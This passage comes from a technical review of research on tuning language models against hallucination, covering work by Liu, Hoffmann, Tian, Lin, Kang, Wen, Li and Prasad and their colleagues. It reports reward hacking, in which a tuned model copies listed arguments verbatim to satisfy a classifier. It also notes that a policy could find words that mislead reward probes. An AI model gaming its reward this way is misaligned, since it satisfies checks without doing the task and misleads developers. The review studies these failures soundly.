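|---|---|---|
| 0 | no tuning | 30% |
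| 0.011 | 9 | 29.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 13.1% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.64% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.0012% |

Running two models doubles the decoding time and memory, although two LoRA models share their frozen weights, which should save much of the extra memory. Mixing the models' weights instead of their logits requires running only one model, which with LoRA has the weights W₀ + λBA. When Liu and colleagues tried weight mixing on the chat model Zephyr-7b, it performed worse than logit mixing.

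They checked the logit rule on two summarisation tasks by retraining the policy at each β. One task rewarded summaries only for a length between 40 and 50. Mixed and retrained models earned similar rewards, and summary quality fell as the length reward rose. The other task used a reward learned from human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. A PaLM 2 judge compared summaries of 1,000 posts, and the mixed models won about as often as the retrained ones, even at λ = 10.

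On the Reddit task, based on the judge's verdicts, β = 0.1 seemed too high for a policy trained by reinforcement learning and too low for one trained with DPO. A developer therefore can't assume that a β that works for one training method will work for another.

The mixed and retrained models agreed less well on a second measure, the share of human-labelled pairs in which a model gave the preferred summary the higher average log probability. The gap grew as λ rose above 1, which Liu and colleagues had expected because the rule then extrapolates beyond the two models it combines.

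### What changed with λ

For the hallucination experiment, Liu and colleagues tried eight values of λ from 0.011 to 10. They print answers to one prompt, about student debt, at three of these values.

At λ = 0.011, the model added the claim about low-income borrowers described earlier. It also described debt relief as "costly and ineffective", while the listed argument was only that debt relief is a temporary bandage on a larger problem. This λ corresponds to a strength of β = 9, at which even a perfect classifier would lower a hallucination rate of 20% only to 18.3%, so the answer is close to what the reference model would write.

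At λ = 2, the answer contained only the two listed arguments, written in normal prose and each introduced with a phrase such as "one argument against forgiveness is". Most of the other words were copied from the list, but that was also true of the arguments it restated at λ = 0.011.

At λ = 5, the model dropped the connecting phrases and copied both arguments word for word, with the stray fragments "301" and "text20" between them. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, because a verbatim copy adds no arguments and so satisfies the classifier.

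The faithful answer comes from an extrapolation to a β of 0.05. The paper doesn't show the answer from the trained model (λ = 1), so readers can't tell whether that model also left out the claim about low-income borrowers.

One possible cause of the copying at λ = 5 is that the reward model scores copies slightly higher than paraphrases. If a copy scores 0.99 and an equally faithful paraphrase scores 0.95, the optimal policy favours the copy by a barely noticeable factor of 1.5 at β = 0.1, but by a factor of 7.4 at β = 0.02.

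The logit rule could also produce copying even with a perfect classifier. Suppose half of the reference model's answers open by copying an argument and never contain hallucinations. The other half open with a paraphrase, and half of those go on to add a hallucination. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy drops nearly all the answers with hallucinations, so copies outnumber paraphrases 2:1. Lowering β further should barely change that ratio, because almost no hallucinations are left. But at the first token, the logit rule uses only the change in the odds of copying, which tuning has moved from 1:1 to 2:1. At λ = 5, the rule raises that twofold change to the fifth power, and the odds become 32:1.

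A policy retrained at β = 0.02 would also copy in the first case, but not in the second. Liu and colleagues report no retrained policies for this task, so the example doesn't show whether the reward or the decoding rule caused the copying. If the reward is biased, a developer needs better labels. If the decoding rule is biased, the developer can use λ only to find a promising β and then retrain at that value, as Liu and colleagues suggest.

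### The automatic rater and the 11 test prompts

To evaluate the tuned model, Liu and colleagues prompted another language model, which they describe only as state of the art. The prompt presents the task as an expert's review and begins with six worked examples. Each example contains a list of arguments, a paragraph based on the list, and a yes or no answer to whether the paragraph contains additional points. The evaluating model then answers the same question for a new list and paragraph.

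This question covers only additions. A paragraph that omits an argument or copies the list verbatim still passes, so the rater could not have flagged the main defect in the answer at λ = 5.

The researchers' results are qualitative and consist of three answers to one prompt and a description of how the writing changed with λ. They report no hallucination rate from this rater and no comparison of its verdicts with people's.

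Counting hallucinations on the 11 test prompts would not have shown much either. If a model hallucinates at rate p, independently on each prompt, it produces 11 clean answers with probability (1 − p)¹¹. So 11 clean answers would still allow a hallucination rate of up to about 24%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. An untuned model with a rate of 20% would produce 11 clean answers about 9% of the time.

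| Test prompts, all answered without hallucination | Highest rate still compatible (95%, one-sided) |
|---|---|
| 11 | 23.8% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A comparison between the untuned and tuned models would be just as weak. At a rate of 20%, the untuned model would hallucinate on about two of the 11 prompts. If the tuned model hallucinated on none, the models would differ on two prompts, both in favour of tuning. If tuning had no effect, two differences would both favour the tuned model a quarter of the time. The models would have to differ on five prompts, all in favour of tuning, before that probability fell below 5%.

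Sampling many answers to each prompt would measure the rate on those 11 prompts precisely, but it would not make the prompts more representative of users' questions. If a tenth of users' questions are of a kind that often causes hallucinations, a random set of 11 contains none of them 31% of the time. The 20 validation prompts have the same weakness when developers use them to choose λ, because one hallucination changes the measured rate by 5 percentage points.

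### 300 rated answers

In 2025, a group at Google that shared two members with the earlier one ran a larger test of tuning with few labels. In *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL*, Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions on controversial topics in the neutral style that Wikipedia asks of its editors. The model received only the question, so it had to supply the arguments itself rather than rewrite a list of them.

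Four writers produced 300 question-and-answer pairs on 89 topics, such as school uniforms and the minimum wage. They criticised each other's drafts and dropped any that still lacked approval after two rounds of revision. At least three annotators scored each answer from 0 to 5. The 172 answers that averaged 3 or more counted as neutral, and the other 128 did not. The writers had made some answers one-sided to give the reward model bad examples to learn from.

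Even this small set of answers took a lot of work to write. Researching and drafting three neutral answers took an hour or two, so the 172 neutral answers would have taken between 57 and 115 hours before any revision. The one-sided answers were much quicker to write. An advantage of training a reward model is that it can learn from these bad answers as well as from good ones, whereas supervised tuning could use only the 132 best.

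Hoffmann and colleagues trained two rank-4 LoRA adapters, one for the reward model and one for the policy, on a base model of about 20 billion parameters. Each adapter had about 4 million trainable parameters, or 0.02% of the base model's total. They report a ROC AUC of 0.993 for the reward model. But they trained the reward model used for tuning on all 300 answers, so none were left to test it.

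The best version of their method began with supervised LoRA tuning on the 132 best answers and continued with reinforcement learning. They compared it with several alternatives:

- supervised LoRA tuning alone
- reinforcement learning with LoRA alone
- supervised tuning of all the weights, with and without reinforcement learning of all the weights afterwards
- best-of-10, using the LoRA reward model to choose among answers from the untuned model.

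The test set combined ten question templates with each of 119 topics, 30 of which were not in the training set. In some templates the user took a side, for example by opposing something and asking for arguments against it. Automatic raters judged whether each of the 1,190 answers was neutral, whether it gave supporting details and whether it oversimplified the issue. The neutrality rater matched the human labels on 95% of the 300 written answers.

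An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives separate results for the 89 training topics and the 30 new ones. Each table cell gives the percentage for training topics first, then for new topics. Every method also included a short instruction that defined the neutral style.

| Method | Neutral | Supporting details | Oversimplified |
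|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 80.6 / 79.7 | 36.9 / 30.7 | 58.2 / 57.0 |
| LoRA, reinforcement learning only | 83.6 / 84.3 | 44.4 / 49.3 | 27.3 / 19.0 |
| Best-of-10 | 87.1 / 86.3 | 69.8 / 69.3 | 15.8 / 15.3 |
| All weights, supervised only | 94.9 / 92.3 | 80.0 / 53.7 | 42.3 / 53.3 |
| All weights, supervised then reinforcement | 96.8 / 95.0 | 84.1 / 62.9 | 37.8 / 38.2 |
| LoRA, supervised only | 96.9 / 97.7 | 58.3 / 66.0 | 31.2 / 31.3 |
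| LoRA, supervised then reinforcement | 99.0 / 99.3 | 84.9 / 86.0 | 8.3 / 9.3 |

Without the instruction, the untuned model was neutral 39.7% of the time on the training topics. A sentence or two of instruction therefore doubled its score before any tuning. A better prompt may achieve part of what tuning on a few hundred labels does, so an experiment on such tuning needs a well-prompted baseline. The two LoRA stages together still raised neutrality to about 94% without the instruction.

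Reinforcement learning raised neutrality by only about 2 points over supervised LoRA tuning, or 24 answers out of 1,190. The gap is smaller than the rater's 5% error rate on the written answers. The much larger gains in the other two columns are stronger evidence that the reward model learned something useful from 300 ratings.

### Overfitting when all weights change

A model that overfits does better on its training data than on anything new. After supervised tuning of all its weights, the model gave supporting details in 80.0% of answers on training topics but only 53.7% on new ones. After reinforcement learning of all the weights, the gap was 21 points. The two LoRA policies that started from the supervised stage did no worse on new topics, and Hoffmann and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between new and training topics for their best model.

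The supervised rows are the fairer comparison because both runs used the same 132 answers and similar numbers of steps, 1,000 for full tuning and 800 for LoRA. In reinforcement learning, full tuning ran for 8,000 steps and LoRA for 2,000, so the longer run may account for some of the overfitting. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the fully tuned models do worse than their LoRA counterparts, but on training topics full supervised tuning produced supporting details more often than supervised LoRA tuning (80.0% to 58.3%). One explanation is that the fully tuned model had memorised details from the training answers and had none for other topics.

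### The supervised start

The policy improved little when trained with LoRA and reinforcement learning alone. It gave neutral answers about 84% of the time, compared with 80% for the untuned model and 97% after supervised LoRA tuning. It also did worse than best-of-10 sampling, which used the same reward model without changing the policy's weights.

In that last comparison, best-of-10 selected better answers from the untuned model's own samples, so the reward model could distinguish good answers from bad, and the samples contained answers worth reinforcing. Training failed to make those answers more likely. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the target was good enough to help, but training did not bring the policy close to it.

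The failure is also relevant to the rewriting experiment, because Liu and colleagues mention no supervised stage on the rewriting task before they tuned PaLM 2 with LoRA against the reward model. That task may be easier, since the list already contains everything the answer needs. Still, a developer who repeats the experiment would be wise to start with supervised tuning on clean answers and to run best-of-n as a check. If best-of-n with the same reward model beats the tuned policy, collecting more labels is probably not the first fix to try.

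Although they used few labels, Hoffmann and colleagues put the total computing time for all their experiments at about 50,000 hours on Google's TPU chips, including searches over learning rates and other settings for most of the methods.

### Neutrality and detail without a check on truth

None of these measurements concerns hallucination. The task gives the model no source, so its answers can't be judged for unsupported content, and the raters did not check claims against the world. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their tuned model still hallucinates. The writers had backed every supporting detail in the training answers with a reliable source, but the researchers thought that tuning on so few answers with LoRA was unlikely to help much with hallucination, and they recommend adding other methods to reduce it.

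The tuning may have increased the number of factual errors. The share of answers with supporting details rose from 35% to 85%, and each added fact, date or figure is something the model can get wrong. For example, the tuned model wrote in one answer that 18 states had laws against partisan gerrymandering as of 2023, a figure the supervised LoRA model did not give. A rater that looks for supporting details credits this figure whether or not it is correct.

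Roit and colleagues saw the opposite when they rewarded entailment. Their summariser became more accurate partly by mentioning fewer details. Rewarding detail and penalising hallucination push the policy in different directions, and a few hundred ratings on neutrality don't show which details are true. The 300 answers are therefore evidence that LoRA and a small set of ratings can teach a policy a style of answering that carries over to new topics. It is still unknown whether the same amount of data can teach it to stop inventing things.

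Hallucination may be harder to classify because the classifier needs the source or knowledge of the world as well as the answer, whereas the answer alone is usually enough to judge whether it presents both sides. Hoffmann and colleagues chose their approach partly because earlier work by an overlapping group had trained good text classifiers on about 80 examples with parameter-efficient methods. Chang and colleagues' classifier did much better with 503 examples than with 70, though the larger set also covered more topics.

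### Evidence from other small-data and LoRA experiments

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) had already compared supervised and reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation, translation and dialogue, and found that combining them worked best. A model with 220 million parameters that received both kinds of training outperformed a supervised model with 3 billion. Reinforcement learning with a learned reward could also outperform supervised training on five times as much data. In a task that rewarded positive film reviews, the policy easily earned a high reward without the KL penalty, but its text became less natural.

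Reports on LoRA from 2026 are mostly favourable. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA in which RLHF with LoRA matched or slightly outperformed full tuning while using much less memory. It also cites a project that improved the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about $9. *PERSA* (2026), which tunes models to give students feedback in their professor's style, cites the method that Hoffmann and colleagues used as one that lowers training costs and maintains quality. These are summaries of other people's experiments, and neither deals with hallucination. They make it less likely that LoRA itself is the obstacle, but they don't specify how many labels would be enough.

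Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) found in *DA-DPO* that LoRA does not always prevent overfitting in models that describe images. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model with rank-32 LoRA and DPO on 180,000 preference pairs. The worse answers in these pairs were generated automatically, for example by having a language model insert errors. Ordinary DPO reduced hallucination but made the model noticeably worse at general image tasks.

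Qiu and colleagues traced the damage to pairs that were too easy. They held out a tenth of the pairs and sorted them by how clearly existing image models separated the better answer from the worse. These models included CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, and a LLaVA model, which supplied the probability of each answer. During training, the reward implied by the policy's probabilities rose quickly on the easiest quarter of the pairs and stayed lower on the hardest quarter. The policy kept adapting to errors it could already recognise and learned less from subtle ones.

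Qiu and colleagues multiply β by a number between 1 and 2 for each pair, with larger values for easier pairs. With a larger β, a smaller change in the policy is enough to make a pair's DPO loss small, after which the pair has little further influence, so easy pairs stop moving the policy away from the reference model sooner. This narrowed the gap between easy and hard pairs, and they report less hallucination and better general performance than with ordinary DPO.

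DPO trains a policy on a fixed set of answers, but Liu and Hoffmann's policies generated new answers throughout training, so they would not necessarily overfit in the same way. A reward model also learns from a fixed set, though, and easy examples, such as those made by deleting an argument from a list, can dominate it too.

The number of labels is therefore a poor guide to whether a set is large enough. If a subtle kind of error accounts for 2% of a model's hallucinations, a random sample of 388 hallucinated responses, as many as Liu and colleagues had for training, contains about eight of that kind. Their 223 evaluation examples would contain two or three, if hallucinations were as common there as in the training set. A reward model could miss the whole category and still have a ROC AUC of 0.99. With a small labelling budget, it makes sense to spend less on clear-cut errors, which automatic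 edits can supply, and more on subtle errors from the model that developers intend to tune.

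## Rewards from fact checks and the model's own knowledge, from 2023

Checking an answer for factual errors means looking up every claim in it, which takes longer than comparing the answer with a supplied list. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier project in which professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes per model-written biography, and labels for 505 biographies cost about $2,000. At those rates, checking the 2,960 biographies used for training in the 2023 paper would have taken about 444 hours and cost nearly $12,000.

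Human labels also go out of date, because tuning changes which mistakes the policy makes. Starting in 2023, several groups therefore tuned the policy using automated fact checks or signs of the model's own uncertainty.

A reward can make a false birth year less likely, but it doesn't supply the correct one. A tuned model could become more accurate by learning new facts or by learning to state mostly facts it already had. Only learning new facts would help a user whose question the original model could not answer.

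### Answers ranked by Wikipedia or by confidence

Tian and colleagues built DPO pairs without human labels. They had Llama-1, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. They scored every answer for truthfulness, paired it with each other answer to the same prompt, and made the higher-scoring answer in each pair the preferred one. This gave up to 13,320 pairs of biographies and 13,500 pairs of medical answers.

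They computed the score in two ways. The first used FActScore, a tool that Min and colleagues published in 2023. GPT-3.5 splits an answer into short claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951", and a smaller model checks each claim against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

The other score needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, and Llama-1 answers the question 20 times. The share of answers in the largest matching group is the model's confidence, and the score is the average confidence over all claims. The questions have to be specific. If the question is only what Yo-Yo Ma plays, the model might split its answers between the cello and basketball, and its measured confidence would be low even if it consistently answers "the cello" when asked which instrument he plays.

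This second score measures how consistently the model answers the question, regardless of whether the biography gave the same answer. If a biography gives 1951 and Llama-1 answers 1955 in 18 of 20 attempts, the claim scores 0.9. The ranking therefore favours biographies whose claims concern questions the model answers consistently, even if some of those claims are wrong.

These are the results for Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters. The claims are averages per answer, as counted by FActScore.

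| Model | Biographies: correct / incorrect claims | Share correct | Medical answers: correct / incorrect claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Meta's chat version, tuned with RLHF | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| DPO, pairs ranked by FActScore | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| DPO, pairs ranked by confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

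Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to rank training pairs and to evaluate the results, so they also hired people to check answers from the Llama-1 models against Wikipedia. The workers rated 58.2% of the facts in the supervised model's biographies as correct, and 84.6% after tuning on FActScore pairs. For medical answers, the figures were 66.2% and 83.8%.

The test covered 59 people and 50 medical conditions that did not appear in the training set, so the tuning is very unlikely to have taught the model facts about them. Yet tuning on the FActScore pairs raised the number of correct claims per biography from 12.2 to 17.1. Most likely, the model could already state these facts but did so only in some samples and produced guesses in others.

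The confidence ranking is a cleaner test because it doesn't use Wikipedia. It reduced incorrect claims in biographies almost exactly as much as FActScore did, although correct claims also fell slightly. Most of the reduction in errors on this task therefore needed no outside facts. FActScore pairs helped more with medical answers, however, and when Tian and colleagues tuned Llama-1 on confidence, incorrect medical claims rose from 6.3 to 6.9 per answer.

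Ranking whole answers brings back the credit-assignment problem, because DPO also makes the false sentences of a preferred answer more likely and the true sentences of a rejected one less likely. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by using a hallucination detector to label each sentence, work that annotators did for M-HalDetect. The policy then learns only from the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

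### When better-informed answers backfire

One way to try to teach a model new facts is to train it on answers that contain them. Lin, Gao and colleagues tested this in *FLAME* (2024), again with biographies and a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. They had the model write some biographies from memory and others with passages retrieved by a search system. They then trained it on each kind separately and tested it, without retrieval, on 183 other people.

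| Llama-2 7B | FActScore | Correct / incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Untuned, with retrieved passages | 55.4 | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| Supervised tuning on answers from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| Supervised tuning on answers with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO, answers from memory ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO, answers with retrieval preferred to answers from memory | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

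The biographies written with retrieval were much more accurate, but training on them made the model less accurate. Supervised tuning reduced accuracy only slightly. After DPO, the model made 34.9 incorrect claims per biography, about 50% more than after supervised tuning on the same kind of answer.

Lin and colleagues think the likely cause is that the retrieved passages contained facts the model hadn't learned. Training on those facts could not teach it what is true of other people, but it could teach it to include similar details, which it then had to make up at test time. The DPO pairs may have had a second problem. The preferred answer always came from one source and the rejected answer from the other, so the policy could lower its loss by learning any difference in style between the two. When the model generated both answers without retrieved passages and only their FActScore differed,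 DPO raised the score to 41.6.

The full FLAME method applies this finding to a general assistant based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. In the ordinary procedure, Lin and colleagues first tuned the model on 3,200 instructions with human-written responses, then used DPO on pairs that the model itself had ranked for how well they followed instructions. FLAME changes both stages:

- The model sorts instructions by whether they call for facts. "Give me a brief history of coffee" does, and a story about a pig who goes to the moon doesn't.
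- For factual instructions, the untuned model's own answers replace the human-written ones in supervised tuning.
- DPO gets additional pairs for factual instructions, ranked by a fact checker that uses retrieval. Lin and colleagues discard a pair if its two answers differ much in how well they follow the instruction.

FLAME's biographies had a FActScore of 47.9, compared with 42.3 for the ordinary procedure. GPT-4 Turbo compared general answers from the two models and preferred FLAME's 51.2% of the time, so the gain in accuracy didn't make answers less helpful. When Lin and colleagues trained the ordinary supervised model on only the factual pairs, its biographies scored 47.1, but its win rate fell to 40.8%.

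The untuned 70-billion-parameter model, shown five example biographies in its prompt, scored 53.1. Ordinary tuning therefore lowered the score by about 11 points, and FLAME recovered about half of that loss. No tuned version beat the prompted original, as one would expect if careful tuning mainly preserves knowledge the model already has. The comparison is slightly uneven because FLAME's biographies were longer, with 25.9 correct claims against 15.3.

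Later methods also try to combine truth with other preferences. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses yes/no factuality labels to correct preference data in which the favoured answer is the less factual one. For summaries, *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) builds DPO pairs from several automatic metrics, so that training doesn't depend on the errors of any single metric.

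### Unfamiliar examples and conservative reward models

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a more general account of why unknown facts do harm. They call a training example unfamiliar if the model can't answer its question before tuning. On such examples, the model has no useful association between question and answer, so the best it can do is learn one blind guess that fits all of them reasonably well:

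P(y) = the distribution that minimises the total loss over the unfamiliar examples

They hypothesized that the tuned model falls back on this guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar. They tested this with multiple-choice questions and Llama-2 7B. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. The model trained on the second set drifted towards B and C on unfamiliar test questions, whatever the right answer was, but still answered familiar questions well.

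In another experiment, on trivia questions, Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know". The tuned model then gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on random questions instead, how often the model gave that reply no longer depended on whether it knew the answer.

This account also applies to reward models. If the unfamiliar answers in a reward model's training data are mostly correct, the reward model learns to give high scores to claims it can't judge. A policy trained on those scores learns to add such claims.

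Kang and colleagues used a reward of +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one, so a claim raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. If the reward model gives every unfamiliar claim a 90% chance of being true, each one adds 1.5 to the expected reward, and the policy learns to make more of them. At 30%, each one subtracts 1.5, and the policy learns to leave them out.

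They trained the cautious kind, which they call a conservative reward model, on answers from the same pretrained model it is built on. Where that model lacks knowledge, its answers are mostly wrong, so the unfamiliar examples get low labels. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, which can correctly state many facts that Llama-2 7B can't. Both reward models had 10,000 training examples per task, labelled by FActScore. They had considered using FActScore itself as the reward but found it too slow and expensive to run during training.

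The policies, also Llama-2 7B with LoRA, wrote biographies and described the plots of books and films. Unlike the conservative reward model, the standard one greatly overestimated the reward on unfamiliar topics. After PPO, policies trained with either reward model made about the same number of true claims, but those trained with the conservative one made far fewer false claims at every level of familiarity. They also made fewer false claims than policies trained with supervised tuning, and at least as many true ones. These results were also scored with FActScore, so they share any errors it made when labelling the training data.

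Answers about the film *The Whales of August* show how the policy improved. The supervised model named a fictional town and the actresses' roles, but got some of the details wrong. The policy trained with the conservative reward model wrote only that the film is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine.

A conservative reward model can't teach a policy facts that the reward model lacks, because it gives unfamiliar claims low scores even when they are true. The method also relies on unfamiliar answers being mostly wrong. On yes/no questions, for instance, guesses are right about half the time, so the labels would discourage guessing less.

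### A separate reward for each statement

DPO and a fixed reward model both learn from answers collected before tuning. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, check every new answer during training. Their method, RLFH, rewards each statement separately, as Fine-Grained RLHF did for sentences, but uses the policy itself instead of human annotators to label the statements.

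For each question, the policy writes an answer, splits it into sentences, and splits those into single statements. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia and labels each statement as correct, wrong or too vague to verify, with separate labels for correct and wrong statements that express uncertainty. It also rates how informative each statement is, from 1 to 5. A text-matching algorithm finds the token where each statement ends in the original answer and places the statement's reward there. PPO then updates the policy.

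The reward has two parts. The truthfulness part multiplies a value for the label by a weight for informativeness. For Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models they tuned, a correct statement has the value 0.45, a vague one −1.0 and a wrong one −1.7. The informativeness part applies to each sentence:

1.2 · log( 1 + max(−0.9, sum of the statements' weights) )

A statement with the top rating has a weight of 1.25. If it is the only one in its sentence, it receives 0.97 for informativeness whether or not it is true. Its total reward is 1.54 if correct and −1.15 if wrong, so including it raises the expected reward if its chance of being correct is above 43%. With the truthfulness part alone, that threshold would be 79%. A statement with the lowest rating has a weight of −0.2 and reduces the reward even when it is correct, which discourages padding an answer with trivial truths.

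Wen and colleagues trained on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from two articles. They tested the policy on other HotpotQA questions, on questions from the SQuADv2 dataset and on biographies. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, judged the answers with a version of FActScore. It gave these percentages of correct statements:

| Model | HotpotQA | SQuADv2 | Biographies | Biography requests answered |
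|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4 | 81.3 | 46.7 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with RLFH | 65.1 | 83.0 | 52.3 | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2 | 77.7 | 48.7 | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with RLFH | 71.4 | 78.6 | 55.8 | 79% |

Part of the gain on biographies came with more refusals, and the tuned Qwen model also made fewer correct statements, 17.5 per biography instead of 20.9. The exception is Llama on HotpotQA, where correct statements rose from 4.6 to 6.2 per answer and incorrect ones fell from 2.4 to 2.1.

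Even there, training had little opportunity to add facts. The policy's input included the retrieved passages only when it acted as the judge, and PPO adjusted its weights only for answers it had written without them. It answered each training question once, and the test used different questions. A policy can learn a fact from this reward only if it first happens to generate it. Llama probably learned to use knowledge it already had more often, which the informativeness part of the reward encourages.

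Separate rewards for each statement helped. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63.9 over the three tests before tuning. When Wen and colleagues summed the same feedback into one reward per answer, the average was 64.7. It was 66.9 with one reward per sentence and 68.6 with one per statement. In the same comparison, the DPO method of Tian and colleagues reached only 64.5. Meta had already preference-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which may have left less for DPO to correct than in the models Tian and colleagues started from.

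The judge didn't need to change along with the policy. With a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the tuned Qwen policy averaged 66.8, the same as when the current policy judged itself. For Llama, judging itself was slightly better than using a frozen copy (68.6 versus 67.5). The judge mostly compares a statement with a passage, so its scores don't depend much on how the policy currently writes. A frozen judge can still score new answers, whereas human labels go out of date mainly because they are attached to old ones.

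### A checklist for coverage and a model for truth

Searching for evidence at every training step is slow. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, did all the searching before training began. They also wanted a reward that would not make answers shorter. Their method, KLCF, prepares two resources from a base model, in the main experiments Qwen2.5-14B:

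1. The base model answers each training question eight times.
2. A small model extracts the claims from these answers, and a verifier compares each claim with ten retrieved Wikipedia documents.
3. The supported claims, without duplicates and unimportant items, become a checklist for that question.
4. The supported and refuted claims together train a truthfulness model, which learns to score a claim without any search.

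During training, another model marks each item on the checklist as consistent with the policy's answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Three rewards follow:

recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

truthfulness = average score of all claims in the answer

For example, if a checklist has ten facts and an answer gives six of them correctly, gets one wrong and omits three, its recall is 0.60 and its precision is 0.86. Li and colleagues settled on weights of a quarter each for recall and precision and a half for truthfulness, so if the truthfulness model gives the answer's claims an average score of 0.70, the combined factual reward is 0.71. They add smaller rewards for readability, format and length, and train the model with GRPO.

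They tested the parts separately. The LongWiki columns show results from a test with long answers, where recall compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32. Automatic fact checkers judged all of these results.

| Qwen2.5-14B | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with ten examples in the prompt | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 |
| GRPO with FActScore as the reward | 54.8% | 0.532 | 0.473 |
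| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 |
| Truthfulness model only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 |
| Checklist and truthfulness model | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 |

With only the truthfulness model, the policy got the highest FActScore but gave much less information. The checklist alone hardly changed accuracy. Using both raised accuracy and kept recall near the base model's level. On LongFact, another test with long answers, the combination also raised recall, from 0.614 to 0.776.

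The policy can reach higher recall without learning new facts. If the base model mentions a certain true fact in a quarter of its answers, there is a 90% chance that at least one of eight answers includes it, so that it can be added to the checklist. The reward then encourages the policy to mention the fact every time. KLCF in effect teaches the policy to put into one answer what the base model spreads over eight. A fact that the base model never mentions can't reach the checklist, however important it is.

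Li and colleagues say this is deliberate. They want the model to express what it learned in pretraining, and they suggest retrieval or human-written data for adding facts. The Wikipedia check keeps many of the base model's false beliefs out of the checklist, but it doesn't replace them with true ones.

Ordinary tuning produces about the same jump as the one from 46.8% to 61.2%. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the developer's own assistant version of the same model, scored 61.1% without KLCF. Applying KLCF to that version raised its FActScore to 65.0% and its LongWiki recall from 0.548 to 0.708. For a model that people would use as an assistant, the method therefore seems to improve coverage more than accuracy.

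Preparing the checklists and reward models took 20 hours. Computing the rewards then took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore. Li and colleagues call this a 5.4-fold reduction, but the two figures imply an 8.3-fold reduction. After about 78 steps, the time saved exceeds the 20 hours of preparation.

### Probes on the model's activations

Tian and colleagues estimated a model's confidence by asking it the same question 20 times. It takes less computation to use the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from these activations, such as whether a claim is likely to be false. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, used probes as the reward for tuning Google's Gemma-3-12B.

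Their training questions came from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 that call for long answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, marked the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and used web search to label each as supported or hallucinated. One probe was trained on these labels to locate each claim in the text, and a second to estimate the probability that the claim is hallucinated.

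When the second probe flags a claim, the policy chooses in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage that does so. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's verdicts, estimate whether a retraction or correction has fixed the problem. The reward multiplies this estimate by scores for legibility and staying on topic, which the original Gemma model assigns.

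During training, the reward probes read the original model's activations on the policy's text, not the policy's own activations. The policy therefore can't raise its score by changing its internal representation of a claim while writing the same words, but it could still find words that mislead the probes.

After training, the system writes 32 possible repairs for each flagged claim, keeps the one that the probes score highest and inserts it into the answer. Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations than with the original model, and they divide the reduction into three parts:

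- 10 percentage points come from the tuned policy making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 come from placing the repairs in the answer while the policy is still writing it, which makes the text that follows more accurate.
- 13 come from the repairs fixing the flagged claims.

Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes whenever the model is used. If the original model hallucinated in 20% of its claims, the complete system would reduce that to 8.4%, while the tuned policy alone would reduce it only to 18%. The probes and inserted repairs reduced hallucination by roughly 31% in the original model without any tuning.

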